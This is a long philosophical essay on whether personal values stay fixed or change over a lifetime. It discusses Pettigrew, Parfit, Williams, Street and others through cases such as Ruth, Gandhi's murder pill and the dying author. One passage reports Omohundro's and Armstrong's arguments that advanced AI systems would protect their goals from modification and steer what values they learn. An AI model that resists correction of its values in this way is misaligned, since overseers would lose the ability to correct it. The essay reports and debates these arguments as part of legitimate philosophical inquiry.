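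This account predicts, for example, that a tax would reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods only a little, and the use of beneficially addictive ones much more. But a writer in Mises Daily, an economics outlet, complains that Stigler and Becker define changes in taste out of existence. The complaint has some force, because nobody can observe consumption capital directly, and an economist can attribute almost any change in behaviour to it. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis can't be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how much it helps economists to explain. However, an assumption can help predict record sales without being true of the listeners. A model in which the woman simply came to care more about music would also predict that she buys more of it.

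### Erik's trip at ninety

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2018) discusses a version of this idea meant for people making decisions, which he calls the Unchanging Utility Solution. It holds that a person's utilities, the numbers that represent how much she values each outcome, stay the same throughout her life even when they seem to change.

The solution works well for Erik. If he pays an extra £50 into his pension this month, the scheme will give him an all-expenses-paid trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now, but at ninety he probably won't. The solution explains why he should turn the offer down. He values bodily pleasure now and will still value it at ninety, but different things will give it to him then.

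One can value a whole course of events by working out how much a person gets, at each moment, of the things she always values, then combining the results, for instance by adding them up. Pettigrew imagines preferring lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If the flavour he prefers that day gives him eight units of pleasure and the other gives him three, sorbet on Monday and chocolate on Friday total 16, while the reverse totals 6. The method also shows the mistake in a joke by his brother, who hated broccoli and didn't want to learn to like it because then he would end up eating it.

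Pettigrew accepts the solution in these cases but not in all. Aneri, for example, is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and conservation work would suit her fairly well. Police work would give her very little room for self-direction, but she expects that it would gradually make her value conformity much more. She would then be slightly more satisfied than in conservation.

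It is hard to say what Aneri values both before and after she joins the police. The most natural answer Pettigrew can find is that she always values getting what she endorses. But what she endorses changes, so this answer seems only to redescribe the change. He thinks the solution still works, because one can add up how much she has, at each moment, of what she endorses at that moment. That gives her a way to choose, but it doesn't show that her values have stayed the same.

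The method also leads to bad advice. Chinara badly wants to have written a novel, and she sees little value in half-written ones. Other writers have told her that the desire disappears once the book is done. She would therefore never have what she wants while she still wants it, which under this method counts against starting. Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to write the novel. Under the same method, Aneri should join the police however much it would change her, provided she ends up even slightly more satisfied. But someone willing to give up her values for a slight gain in satisfaction hardly seems to hold them.

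We can name what stays constant in Erik's case, and it helps predict what he will want. "Getting what she endorses" stays constant for Ruth, but it does for everyone else too, and two people who share it can disagree completely about how to live. So it couldn't settle a disagreement between Ruth at 25 and Ruth at 60.

### What would count against fixed ends

Ammann's main objection is that one can always invent a deeper value. If someone loses interest in the box, we can say that she really valued chocolates. If she loses interest in chocolates, we can say that she really valued tasty food, and if she loses interest in food, pleasure. Some description will always be abstract enough to cover her values both before and after a change. But a claim that would fit any change doesn't explain why one change happened and not another. For example, we can't predict whether Garry will take to jazz next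 just from knowing that he seeks pleasure.

She adds that abstract descriptions are a poor guide for people deciding what to care about. Garry is much more likely to open a book if his friend Harriet tells him what she finds marvellous in poetry than if she tells him that poetry is an effective strategy for getting pleasure.

The fixed-ends view can be tested if its defenders name the final value in advance. If Garry reads poetry only for pleasure, he should drop it once something else pleases him as much for less effort. But if he keeps reading through a winter of grief in which no poem pleases him, and would refuse a pill that gave the same pleasure without the poems, he wants something from poetry besides pleasure. Likewise, if Ruth keeps the feasts only to belong, she should be willing to stop on learning that her children would visit just as often without them. If she would still keep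 them by herself, she values the custom itself.

A defender of fixed deeper values also has to say which belief changed, as the chocolate lover's did when she opened the box. This is sometimes difficult, as when Rokeach's criticism led people to re-rank their values and it made little difference whether they thought the criticism was valid. A defender could reply that they had wanted approval all along. That reply is fair only if he can say what would have shown that they didn't want approval, because otherwise he has just found another deeper value to fit the result.

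The weaker claim that some values are harder to change than others is much more plausible. People rarely stop minding hunger, but their liking for particular foods changes. Ammann accepts this claim, since values that rarely change can still change.

### Attitudes to things one has never thought of

Ammann's favourite argument against fixed values starts from the limits of the human mind. It runs as follows:

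1. People have limited mental resources.
2. So nobody begins life with a complete picture of everything the world might contain.
3. So people sometimes meet situations that they have never considered and have no attitude towards.
4. To cope, they sometimes have to form an attitude.
5. Because the situation is new to them, they can't have held that attitude before, so forming it changes their values.

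She calls this the argument from open-endedness. New contraceptives, for instance, raised questions about sex, marriage and women's rights that people had not faced before, and artificial wombs would raise more.

The first four steps are hard to deny, but the fifth moves too quickly from a new situation to a new value. A general value can cover things that nobody has thought of. A man who hates suffering but has never heard of octopuses doesn't need a new value to object when a cook boils one alive. He only needs to learn that it can suffer. Ammann considers the reply that people already held such attitudes in a hidden form. She answers that people's pictures of the world would then have had to include from the start everything they would ever have an attitude towards. But this follows only if people can't value anything more general than the particular things they have pictured.

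The argument is stronger where a person's general values leave a new question open. Suppose that a woman who values freedom hears about artificial wombs. These might free women from the burdens of pregnancy, or let employers press women not to take time off for it. She has never had to decide which of these freedoms matters more. When she decides, she makes her value more definite, as Clara did with honesty. The claim that full information and reflection would have led her to the same answer anyway needs its own defence. So the argument gives good reason to think that people refine and extend their values, but less reason to think that they ever exchange one final value for another.

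### Whether a child already holds her adult values

People who think values stay fixed can also say that a child already has her adult values in latent form, and that growing up only brings them out. Ammann replies with the example of a child who finds all violence atrocious. She could grow up to be a pacifist who thinks people must resist violence of any kind. She could equally come to support a strong state because she believes its monopoly on force keeps the peace.

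If one of these outcomes is already settled and we just can't tell which, Ammann argues, the theory posits hidden values without helping us predict anything. It would also be hard to justify raising a child on the assumption that her values are already decided. If the outcome instead depends on the child's experiences and the ideas she meets, her early horror makes some adult values more likely than others without determining them, and her values do change.

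A defender could answer that the two adults share a final value, because both want less violence and disagree only about the factual question of whether strong states reduce it. This is true of some pacifists. But suppose the pacifist would refuse to strike a man even if the blow were certain to prevent ten worse ones, while the supporter of the strong state would want her to strike. They would then disagree even though they agree about the facts, because the supporter wants as little violence as possible and the pacifist wants never to commit any. A six-year-old who cries at the sight of a fight hasn't taken either side, so whichever view she later adopts will add something that wasn't in her first reaction.

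### The belief in a true self

Many people nevertheless feel that everyone has an inner core, which psychologists call the "true self". *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) describes five experiments on which traits Americans think matter most to who a person is.

| What participants imagined | Number of participants | What they rated or chose | Result for moral traits | Highest result for other traits |
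|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim loses one mental faculty after a partial brain transplant | 148 | How far they disagreed that he was still Jim (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 3.7 (memories; desires) |
| A pill removes a single trait | 209 | How much the person changed (0 to 100%) | 60.7% | 51.8% (personality) |
| Jim's soul moves to a new body | 318 | How far they agreed that a trait would go with it (1 to 7) | 4.73 | 4.21 (memories) |
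| Someone is reincarnated with the true self intact | 118 | Which of two traits, one moral and one not, was likelier to survive | Each chosen 58.5 to 89.0% of the time | 46.6% (creativity) |
| A friend has changed over forty years | 79 | How much each change altered his true self (0 to 100%) | 62.3% | 45.3% (personality) |

Moral traits ranked first every time. When the transplant left Jim's mind unchanged, the average was only 2.3, so new brain tissue alone had little effect on people's ratings. In the last experiment, which is closest to ordinary life, participants imagined meeting a friend whom they had known when they themselves were 25 and had not seen for forty years. On average they thought becoming cruel would alter his true self by 71 per cent, becoming honest by 61 per cent, and coming to hate gardening by 19 per cent.

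People also tend to think the true self is good. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) had participants read about people who changed for better or worse, such as a man who became a loving father or a deadbeat one. Participants then said whether the change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. The 130 participants attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad ones. In a second study, with 201 participants, liberals and conservatives each tended to attribute changes that matched their own politics to the true self.

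Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans and confirmed both results. On a 0-to-1 measure of effect size, the difference between good and bad changes fell from 0.39 to 0.20, while the effect of politics rose from 0.04 to 0.35. They also mention a successful replication of Strohminger and Nichols's work. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman report in their review, *The True Self*, that people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia also think the true self is good. Buddhist Tibetans explicitly deny that there is a self, yet they too consider moral features the most central to a person's essence.

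These experiments show what people believe about the self, but not whether anyone has a true self. Strohminger and Nichols describe their aim as finding out what drives ordinary people's theories of identity. Their participants judged imaginary people, so the experiments didn't measure whether any real person's deepest values stayed the same.

People's politics seem to affect these judgements, which is a reason to distrust them. According to Strohminger and colleagues, liberals tend to count a man's homosexual urges as part of his true self, and conservatives tend not to. Both groups read the same description of the same man, so at least one must be wrong, and both seem to be relying on their own values. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, a summary of the review, also notes that people see a wide range of non-human things as essentially good. The belief in a good inner self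 may therefore come from a general habit of attributing hidden essences to things, in which case people would hold it whether or not such a self existed.

Participants didn't clearly think of the true self as fixed, either. They thought that a moral change would alter the friend's true self by more than half, whereas a fixed true self would have been the same after forty years, whatever else about him was different.

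The belief still affects how people judge one another. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports five experiments in which belief in a virtuous true self influenced participants' judgments of what a person valued, whether he was happy and whether he deserved praise or blame. So a friend who prizes independence will probably think Ruth at 60 has lost herself, while a cousin who shares her love of the old customs will probably think she has found herself. Ruth herself would probably say, at each of the three ages, that her current self was the real one.

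## Whether present values can be the only standard

If Ruth would call her current self the real one at every age, looking for her true self won't tell her which age to trust. She might conclude that she can judge only by what she cares about now. The argument for this is short:

1. To judge whether a change in her values is for the better, a person needs a standard.
2. She can apply only values that she holds.
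3. The only values she holds are her present ones.
4. So only her present values can be the standard.

Suppose Ruth is 25, and an aunt tells her that she will come to love the old customs and be a better woman for it. Ruth can answer that "better" has to mean better by somebody's values, that she has only her own, and that by those she would be worse.

The weak point is the second premise. In one sense Ruth can apply values she doesn't hold. She can work out what her grandmother would have thought of the flat, just as a magistrate can apply a law she would have voted against. But Ruth can't accept her grandmother's verdict as her own without some reason that she already recognises. If the premise means only this, it is plausible, but it shows only that Ruth has to judge from her present values, not that satisfying them is all that matters.

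These are different claims, because a person can care now about things other than getting what she now wants. Suppose Ruth at 25 thinks that people of every age, including herself at 60, should run their own lives. Judging entirely from her present values, she would conclude that a woman of 60 who loves the feasts should keep them. Similarly, Ruth can use only her present beliefs to decide whether it will rain, but the rain doesn't depend on them, and she may believe that the forecaster knows better than she does.

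### Parfit's present-aim theory

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses the present-aim theory, which is close to the claim that only present values count. It holds that what a person has most reason to do depends on what she wants at the time of acting. Its main rival, the self-interest theory, holds that she has most reason to do whatever would be best for her over her whole life. Both are theories about reasons for action, not about changes in values. But if only present desires give Ruth reasons, then at 25 she has no reason to prepare for the tastes she will have at 60 unless she already cares about her future self.

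Parfit distinguishes three versions of the present-aim theory, including an instrumental and a deliberative one. On the instrumental version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires for things she wants for their own sake, whatever they are. On the deliberative version, she has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires she would have at the time of acting if she knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and was free from distorting influences.

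Parfit defends the critical version, on which some desires give no good reason for acting even if they survive all this. He imagines a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except when it will come on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday and that he will be the one suffering. Parfit thinks the man's preference is irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

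The critical version can also include desires that everyone ought to have, such as concern for other people's needs. Parfit allows it to require that people care equally about all the parts of their own lives, though this concern need not come before all others. A person's present desires still matter, but something besides those desires determines which of them count. So Parfit, the philosopher best known for the present-aim theory, doesn't believe that present values are the only standard. *Parfit's P*, a later chapter on the theory, notes that he treats it as a class of theories and recommends only the critical kind.

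The present-aim theory also differs from selfishness about the present moment, though the two are easy to confuse. Parfit describes a person in agony that will end for good in one minute. If she presses a button, the agony will stop at once but return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. Someone who cared only about her present state of mind should press the button. On the present-aim theory, she shouldn't if what she most wants now is to avoid fifty years of agony. The theory also allows that she could rationally die to save several strangers, if she cares more about their survival than her own. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, likewise distinguishes the view that reasons come from a person's desires from the view that they come from her own interests.

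### Williams and Street

Bernard Williams reached a related view in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach the motive for it by sound deliberation from motives she already has. He counted desires, loyalties, projects and ways of judging as motives. In one of his examples, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He has no reason to drink it, because his wish to do so rests on a mistake.

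His other well-known example, from a story by Henry James, is closer to Ruth's case. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because of their military tradition, although he hates everything about military life. Williams thought this was false unless something in Owen's own motives could lead him to join. Without such a motive, his family might still be disappointed and call him ungrateful, but they couldn't truthfully say that he was ignoring a reason he had.

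On this view, Ruth has a reason to keep the feasts, as her aunt says, only if Ruth could come to see it by reasoning from her present values. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because Williams counted imagining what a way of life would be like as part of deliberation, and he accepted that this could give a person new desires and remove old ones. If Ruth loved her grandmother and had never pictured the table without her, an hour spent honestly imagining it might be enough for Ruth to see the reason.

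Sharon Street goes further and applies the idea to what makes judgements about reasons true. She defends constructivism, the view that truths about what a person has reason to do depend on that person's own evaluative attitudes. For Street, a judgement about reasons is correct for a person if it would withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of everything else they value. Ruth can therefore be mistaken about her own reasons. She may resent her mother's advice as an attack on her independence while following her friends' advice on everything. If she noticed this, she might find that nothing else she cares about supports treating the two differently.

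| View | What a person's reasons depend on | How a present value can be mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental present-aim theory | Her present desires as they are | It can't be |
| Deliberative present-aim theory | What she would want now if informed and clear-headed | It wouldn't survive the facts or clear thinking |
| Critical present-aim theory | Her present desires, minus the irrational ones, plus any that are required | It is irrational, whatever she thinks of it |
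| Williams | Where sound deliberation could take her from her present motives | It rests on a false belief or wouldn't survive deliberation |
| Street | What withstands scrutiny from everything she values | It conflicts with the rest of what she values |

Only the first view treats present values as beyond criticism. The others differ most over an imagined man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Parfit thinks he is irrational even if his values are consistent. Street has argued that he would be making no mistake if his indifference really fitted with everything else he cared about, and that he seems irrational to us partly because nobody is like that.

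Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes another view that starts from present values but can move beyond them. On this view, to ask what is right is to ask what a person's current way of deciding would lead to if we extended it in certain directions, for instance by supposing that she knew more. Ruth's present attachment to independence would be part of the input but might be missing from the result.

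### Gandhi and the murder pill

A separate argument concerns what people will do to keep their values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, popularized its best-known example, in which someone offers Gandhi, a perfect pacifist, a pill that would make him want to kill. In the version told by erratio, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, the pill would make murder seem acceptable to him without changing his other values. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want his future self to do things his current self objects to.

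It makes no difference that after taking the pill he would be perfectly content with it. Let U stand for how good an outcome is by his present values. He should keep those values if

expected U if he keeps them > expected U if he changes them.

Suppose U falls by one for each murder he commits. If he refuses the pill, he expects to commit none, so U is 0. If he takes it, he expects to commit three, so U is −3. The second future might score higher on his new values, but he decides using his present ones.

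Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, the measures of what they aim at, from modification, though he describes exceptional systems that would want to change theirs. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, applies the point to machines meant to learn their values while they work. Such a machine already acts on the values it has, which gives it many chances to influence what it learns. People can also influence which values they learn. Ruth at 25 might avoid her family's feasts because she suspects she would enjoy them.

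*What I Think, If Not Why*, an essay by Yudkowsky, describes an AI whose values would freeze forever once it could improve itself with guaranteed results. Few people could do anything comparable, because they often don't see a change in their values coming, and it usually happens gradually, over years in a job or a marriage.

The argument also fails for some things people care about. Gandhi wants there to be no murders even if he stops minding them, but a diner who wants dessert only if he still has an appetite for it has no reason to refuse a pill that would remove that appetite. So we should expect people to protect their moral convictions much more than their tastes.

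Even Gandhi might sometimes take the pill. erratio asks what he should do if a serial killer were waiting under his bed, or if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a disastrous AI. In the second case, his own values might favour taking the pill if he wants as few people as possible to die by violence, but they wouldn't if his aim is never to kill anyone himself.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, attack the argument more directly by denying that rational agents must preserve their goals in order to achieve them. An agent acts irrationally, in the relevant sense, if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. It may do everything the goal requires until it gives the goal up, and after that it no longer has the goal, so it isn't failing to pursue it. They think the agent therefore never acts irrationally just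 by giving the goal up.

This is convincing when a goal lapses. A man who stops caring about his stamp collection hasn't made a mistake about how to complete it. It is harder to accept for the pill, because Gandhi swallows it while he is still a pacifist and knows what he will do afterwards. Swallowing it seems a poor means to his present goal. But Southan and colleagues also point to a reason for refusing that has nothing to do with efficiency. In a forum discussion of the paper, one of them says an agent who believes an act is wrong may have a reason not to become someone who will do it. Gandhi surely believes that murder is wrong, so some of the example's force may come from this belief and not from the general logic of goals.

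The preservation argument explains why people resist some changes, but it can't show that they are right to. Suppose someone offers a contract killer a pill that would make him hate killing. He enjoys his work and wants to continue, and he knows the pill would make him stop. By his present values, he should refuse it for the same reason Gandhi should.

The case for present values is stronger when they are attachments to particular people. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, considers a man who could take a pill that would replace his attachments with others that would give him greater well-being. The essay concludes that he shouldn't take it if he thinks honouring his own attachments is more important than the possible gain. Its author expects most utilitarians, who judge acts by how much well-being they produce, to disagree. A father who would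 gladly swap his love for his daughter for a more rewarding love of someone else's child hardly seems to love her. His love gives him a reason to refuse the pill, but he has that reason because of his daughter, not because the love is one he currently has.

### What Ruth could have said at twelve

At 12, Ruth valued obedience, and she could have followed the same four steps to conclude that obedience was the only standard available to her. By that standard, a taste for independence would have looked like a decline, and she should have accepted any offer to prevent it. At 25, she is glad that nobody made one. But the argument doesn't depend on her age or on what she values, so if it justifies her in judging by independence at 25, it also justified her in judging by obedience at 12.

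As a defender could say, Ruth at 25 is probably better placed because she knows more and has seen more of life. But then her values get their authority from her knowledge rather than from being her present values. The same argument also favours Ruth at 60, who has seen more still.

The defender does better to accept the symmetry. Ruth was entitled to judge by obedience at twelve and is entitled to judge by independence now, just as two people can each truthfully call a different place "here". The defender can support this with an argument that Parfit draws from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. An egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness. Sidgwick thought one could equally ask the egoist why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later.

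Parfit notes that the self-interest theory allows a person to give special weight to himself, but not to the time at which he acts. A wholly impartial morality allows neither, and the present-aim theory allows both. If Ruth may care more about her own life than her neighbour's, even though her neighbour could say the same, then perhaps she may also favour what she values now, even though at twelve she could have said the same about her values then.

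The analogy makes the position consistent, but not attractive as a guide to changing one's mind. A woman who favours her own interests can still admit that her neighbour's interests matter just as much to the neighbour, and give way when she has little at stake. If present values are the only standard, Ruth at 25 can't give way like this to her later values unless she already cares about what she will want later. Pettigrew calls this a tyranny of the current self, under which a person could break free of her present values only if doing so served those same values. He also thinks it would be the same kind of mistake to let any other self decide alone, even one's best self.

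Ruth can therefore still start from independence and use it when she judges, but the objection is a reason not to treat her verdict as final. She knows that at twelve she could have reached an equally confident verdict by the same steps, and she now thinks that verdict would have been wrong.

### When a person wants to value something else

Gandhi wants to remain a pacifist, but people often have mixed feelings about their own values, and then the preservation argument can favour a change. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that the ability to endorse or reject one's own desires is part of what makes someone a person. His example is an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. If the addict could take a pill that removed the craving, he would be acting on one of his own desires by taking it.

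Pettigrew gives the example of Giang, who isn't struggling with anything. Giang values seriousness in his books, his work and his conversations, and doesn't value frivolity at all. When he watches his friends joke, he knows he could join in and even enjoy it, but he thinks it would be a waste of time. Still, he would like to value seriousness a little less and frivolity a little more. He thinks his friend Gail has the balance right, and he is sure that spending time with her would gradually move his preferences towards hers.

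On what Pettigrew calls the Utility of Utility Solution, Giang should be guided by which values he wants to have. One way to do this is to score each option by each set of values he might hold, then weight the scores by how much he would like to hold that set. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that by his present values an evening with a serious book scores 9 and an evening of jokes scores 1, while by Gail's values the book scores 5 and the jokes score 8. If he gives his own present values a weight of 0.2 and Gail's a weight of 0.8, then

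- the book scores 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8
- the jokes score 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.6

and Giang should go and joke with Gail, although he still sees almost no value in it.

Pettigrew thinks this is the right advice for Giang, but he doubts that such second-order attitudes can settle cases in general, because they often change along with the values they are about. A woman may prefer to remain childless and be glad she has that preference, but if she had a child, she might prefer being a parent and be glad of that preference instead. At each time she would approve of the values she has then, so her approval gives her no way to choose between them. She could ask which attitudes she would like to have towards her values, but her answer may change too, and she could go on asking about each further attitude. Pettigrew illustrates the difficulty with someone who wishes he preferred Handel to a television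 talent show but hates himself for the snobbery of that wish.

He also sees no reason why a person's view of her values should outrank the values themselves. If someone believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C, she has to give up one of these beliefs, but it could be either. In the same way, Giang could stop wishing to be more frivolous. He might realise that he only envies Gail because people like her, and decide that he was right about jokes after all. Parfit leaves this question open too. He says that on the critical present-aim theory one may give no weight to desires that a person wishes he didn't have, but he doesn't say that one must.

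A defender of present values can fairly point out that Giang's wish to change is one of his present attitudes, so he is still judging by those attitudes when he seeks out Gail. His case rules out only the cruder idea that he should do whatever best satisfies his present ranking of seriousness over frivolity. Ruth may have had a similar wish at twelve. If she prized obedience but also wished she could be as fearless as an older cousin, judging by her values at the time needn't have kept her from changing.

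### If some values are correct

Ruth and her aunt have been arguing as though values must always belong to someone. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Parfit became one of the best-known defenders of this view. According to The New York Review of Books, his later treatise argues that reasons are objective and that moral judgements can be true. If moral realists are right, Ruth's present values may still be her best evidence about how to live, but they don't make an answer correct.

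Pettigrew examines a precise version of this idea, the One True Utility Solution. It assumes that there is a single correct scale of how valuable everything is, and that a person's values at any time reflect her opinion about that scale:

how much she values an option = the sum, over every scale that might be correct, of (her confidence in that scale) × (the option's value on it)

He illustrates it with Effie, who is 20 and deciding whether to join the army. She doesn't mind much either way, but she has seen other people's values develop in their twenties and expects that by 30 she will either value a soldier's life highly or think very little of it. She thinks both outcomes are equally likely, whatever she chooses now.

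| | Enlist | Don't enlist |
|---|---|---|
| Value if scale A is correct | 9 | 5 |
| Value if scale B is correct | 1 | 5 |
| Effie at 20, 50% confident in each scale | 5 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, 90% confident in A | 8.2 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, 90% confident in B | 1.8 | 5 |

Effie now values enlisting at 5, halfway between 8.2 and 1.8. Her present view already reflects what she expects to learn, so she doesn't have to choose between relying on her present view and relying on her future one.

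It does so because Effie satisfies the Reflection Principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed for beliefs in general. It holds that, because a person will know more later, her confidence in something now should equal the average of the levels of confidence she might have later, weighted by how likely each is. For example, if she is certain that tomorrow she will be 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 70 per cent confident today.

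But later selves don't always know more. Pettigrew imagines having just eaten magic mushrooms. He knows from experience that in ten minutes he will be confident that he is floating in outer space, but that gives him no reason to believe it now. A weaker principle avoids this problem by requiring a person to defer only to later opinions that are rational and that she will reach rationally.

Pettigrew tests the weaker principle on two men. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he thinks this change will be irrational drift, he can ignore it and make the commitment. His partner Franklin prefers health charities and knows he will come to prefer educational ones. Franklin sees nothing irrational in that later preference or in how he will come to it, yet he doesn't seem obliged to adopt it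 today. So the weaker principle fails as well, because evidence can allow more than one reasonable opinion, and moving from one to another isn't always learning.

A person should still treat the opinions of her other selves as evidence and decide how much each is worth. Pettigrew borrows a case from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec to show how much the worth of an opinion can vary. Ten people in a room judge whether a series of claims are true. Nine of them always agree and are always right, while the tenth gets it wrong, and nobody can predict who that will be. If you judge a claim to be true, you are therefore 90 per cent confident. You then ask one of the others at random, who disagrees. If you did this with 100 claims, you would be right about 90, and for about 10 of those you would happen to ask the one person who was wrong. You would be wrong about the other 10, and anyone you asked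 would disagree. You would therefore be right in half of the 20 or so disagreements, so your confidence should drop to 50 per cent. If the other person agrees, it should rise to 100 per cent.

On this view, Ruth at 25 should ask what her later turn to tradition would be evidence of. If years of family life would show her something about the customs that she can't see from her flat, she should move some way towards them now. If loneliness would simply wear her down, she should move less or not at all. She still decides from her present opinions, after taking into account those of her other selves. Pettigrew thinks this is fair to her other selves, because all of them are trying to find out the same thing. If values weren't attempts to find out anything, Ruth at 60 could complain that Ruth at 25 had collected information about her wants but given no weight to the wants themselves.

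Pettigrew rejects the One True Utility Solution all the same, because it requires too many objective facts about value. He accepts some, for instance that the destruction of the world would be worse than a scratch on his finger. But the solution also requires facts about whether conformity is better than self-direction, whether a life among books is better than a life in nature, and by exactly how much in each case. Without all of these, there is no single correct scale for Effie or Ruth to be uncertain about. Someone could reply with a more modest realism, on which there may be a truth about whether cruelty is bad but none about whether Ruth should prefer her flat to the feasts. That is easier to believe, but then Ruth can't use the moral truth to judge the change she most wants to judge.

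### Street's evolutionary challenge

Even if moral truths exist, Ruth's values are evidence about them only if those values are at least somewhat reliable. Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that realists can't explain why people's values would be reliable. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, and most people now think they have strong reasons to look after their children. Street asks realists how this influence is related to the moral truths they believe in.

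If there is no relation between selection's influence on our values and moral truth, it would be an astonishing coincidence if selection had pushed people towards the truth, and realists would have to accept that most of our values are probably mistaken. If there is a relation, the obvious suggestion is that recognising moral truths helped our ancestors survive, but Street considers this a poor scientific explanation. Caring for one's children leads to more surviving children whether or not there is a moral truth about it, so the truth adds nothing to the explanation. She concludes that we should give up realism. If what a person has reason to do depends on what she values, as constructivists think, it is no coincidence that her values are related to her reasons.

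David Enoch, a realist, replies that the coincidence is much smaller than it looks. If survival is at least usually good, then selection pushed people towards valuing things that really are good when it pushed them towards values that helped them survive and bring up children, although it wasn't detecting goodness. Street objects that this assumes a moral claim, that survival is good, when the reliability of our moral claims is in doubt. Realists answer that nobody could defend any way of forming beliefs without relying on some of them. For example, we couldn't show that eyesight is reliable without at some point using our eyes or another sense.

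Neither side has a decisive answer. Constructivism avoids the coincidence, but it has an implication that many people won't accept. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people and has no values that conflict with this, would have no reason to stop. Anyone who is sure that he would have a reason has some grounds for realism, although Street would say that natural selection helps explain why they feel so sure.

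If Enoch's reply works, it supports only very general values. It might reassure Ruth that pain is bad and that her children matter, which she would believe at any age. It does much less to show whether independence matters more than tradition. People's views on that also shift with their jobs, their friends and the language they hear every day, and these influences would often have moved them whichever view was true. So even a realist should be cautious about treating Ruth's strong feelings at 25, or at 60, as good evidence that she has ranked the two correctly.

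## Whether values a person has given up still count

Ruth valued obedience as a child and independence in her twenties, and by 60 she has given up both. If her present values aren't decisive, perhaps the ones she gave up should count too, though most people's first reaction is that they shouldn't.

As a small boy, the philosopher Richard Hare wanted to drive trains. He imagined being offered the job years later, when he had graduated in classics and was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature, and asked whether his boyhood ambition should count at all. Parfit wanted above all to be a poet when he was young, and after losing the desire he wondered whether it still gave him any reason to write poems. Pettigrew quotes both men and adds the case of Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band and explore the emotional side of life through music. Two weeks ago her values changed, and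 she now most wants to understand the subatomic world. On the same day, friends ask her to join their new band and a university offers her a place to study physics.

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what you wanted ten years ago. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) repeats Brandt's example of a six-year-old who decides he would like to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, but at fifty doesn't want to. If past desires counted as future ones do, he would have some reason to ride it anyway, and prudent people would have to keep track of what they used to want and for how long.

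Some of these desires are easy to dismiss. The six-year-old presumably wanted the ride only if he would enjoy it, and Hare's ambition probably rested on a small boy's idea of the job. But Parfit had wanted to be a poet whether or not he went on wanting it. He suggested another reason why old values seem to lose their force. Someone whose fundamental values change must think she now has a better view of her reasons, so an abandoned value is like an abandoned belief. A woman who used to think whales were fish gives that opinion no weight when she answers a quiz.

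This argument works only if the change was a correction. Blandine may simply have come to care about something else without discovering that she was wrong about music, in which case nothing has refuted her old values. A single convincing exception would also refute Brandt's claim, because, as Pettigrew formulates it, every past self must get a weight of zero in every decision.

### A deathbed, a manuscript and an estate

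Brandt considered one possible exception, which he credited to Parfit and James Griffin. In Pettigrew's version, Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has valued facing death without the comfort of an afterlife. On his deathbed he is terrified and now wants a priest. If past values are irrelevant, he should call one, because he will form no new values before he dies. Many people find this hard to accept. Brandt replied that Bill's new desire isn't "ideal", so we can ignore it. But Brandt had already ruled out Bill's past values, so Bill would have no values left to base his decision on.

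Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his old values and is only tempted, like a man who reaches for the chocolates while still caring more about his health. Pettigrew compares Bill with Brenda, an atheist art lover who sees Michelangelo's Pietà on a trip to the Vatican, goes back to it every day and converts. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and she calls for a priest before she dies. Few people would object to her request. So Bill's case probably troubles us because we doubt that he has really changed, not because we are loyal to the man he used to be.

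In the case of the dying author, a man soberly stops caring about posthumous fame just as he finishes his masterpiece, so temptation doesn't explain the change. Bricker distinguishes two ideas of prudence that differ on whether he should publish. On one, only present and future preferences matter, so he should leave the manuscript unpublished. On the other, which Bricker develops, a prudent person makes the most of his whole life, seen from no particular moment in it, so the decades in which the author wanted fame count along with his last hour. But Bricker leaves open whether it is rational to be prudent in this sense. The author could agree that publishing would make his life as a whole more prudent and still ask why he should care about that.

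Parfit's Russian nobleman tries to settle such a conflict in advance. Because he is a socialist, he intends to give the peasants the vast estates he will inherit in several years. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless he revokes it with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse that consent if he ever changes his mind, and he wants her to think of the man who asks for it as a corrupted later self.

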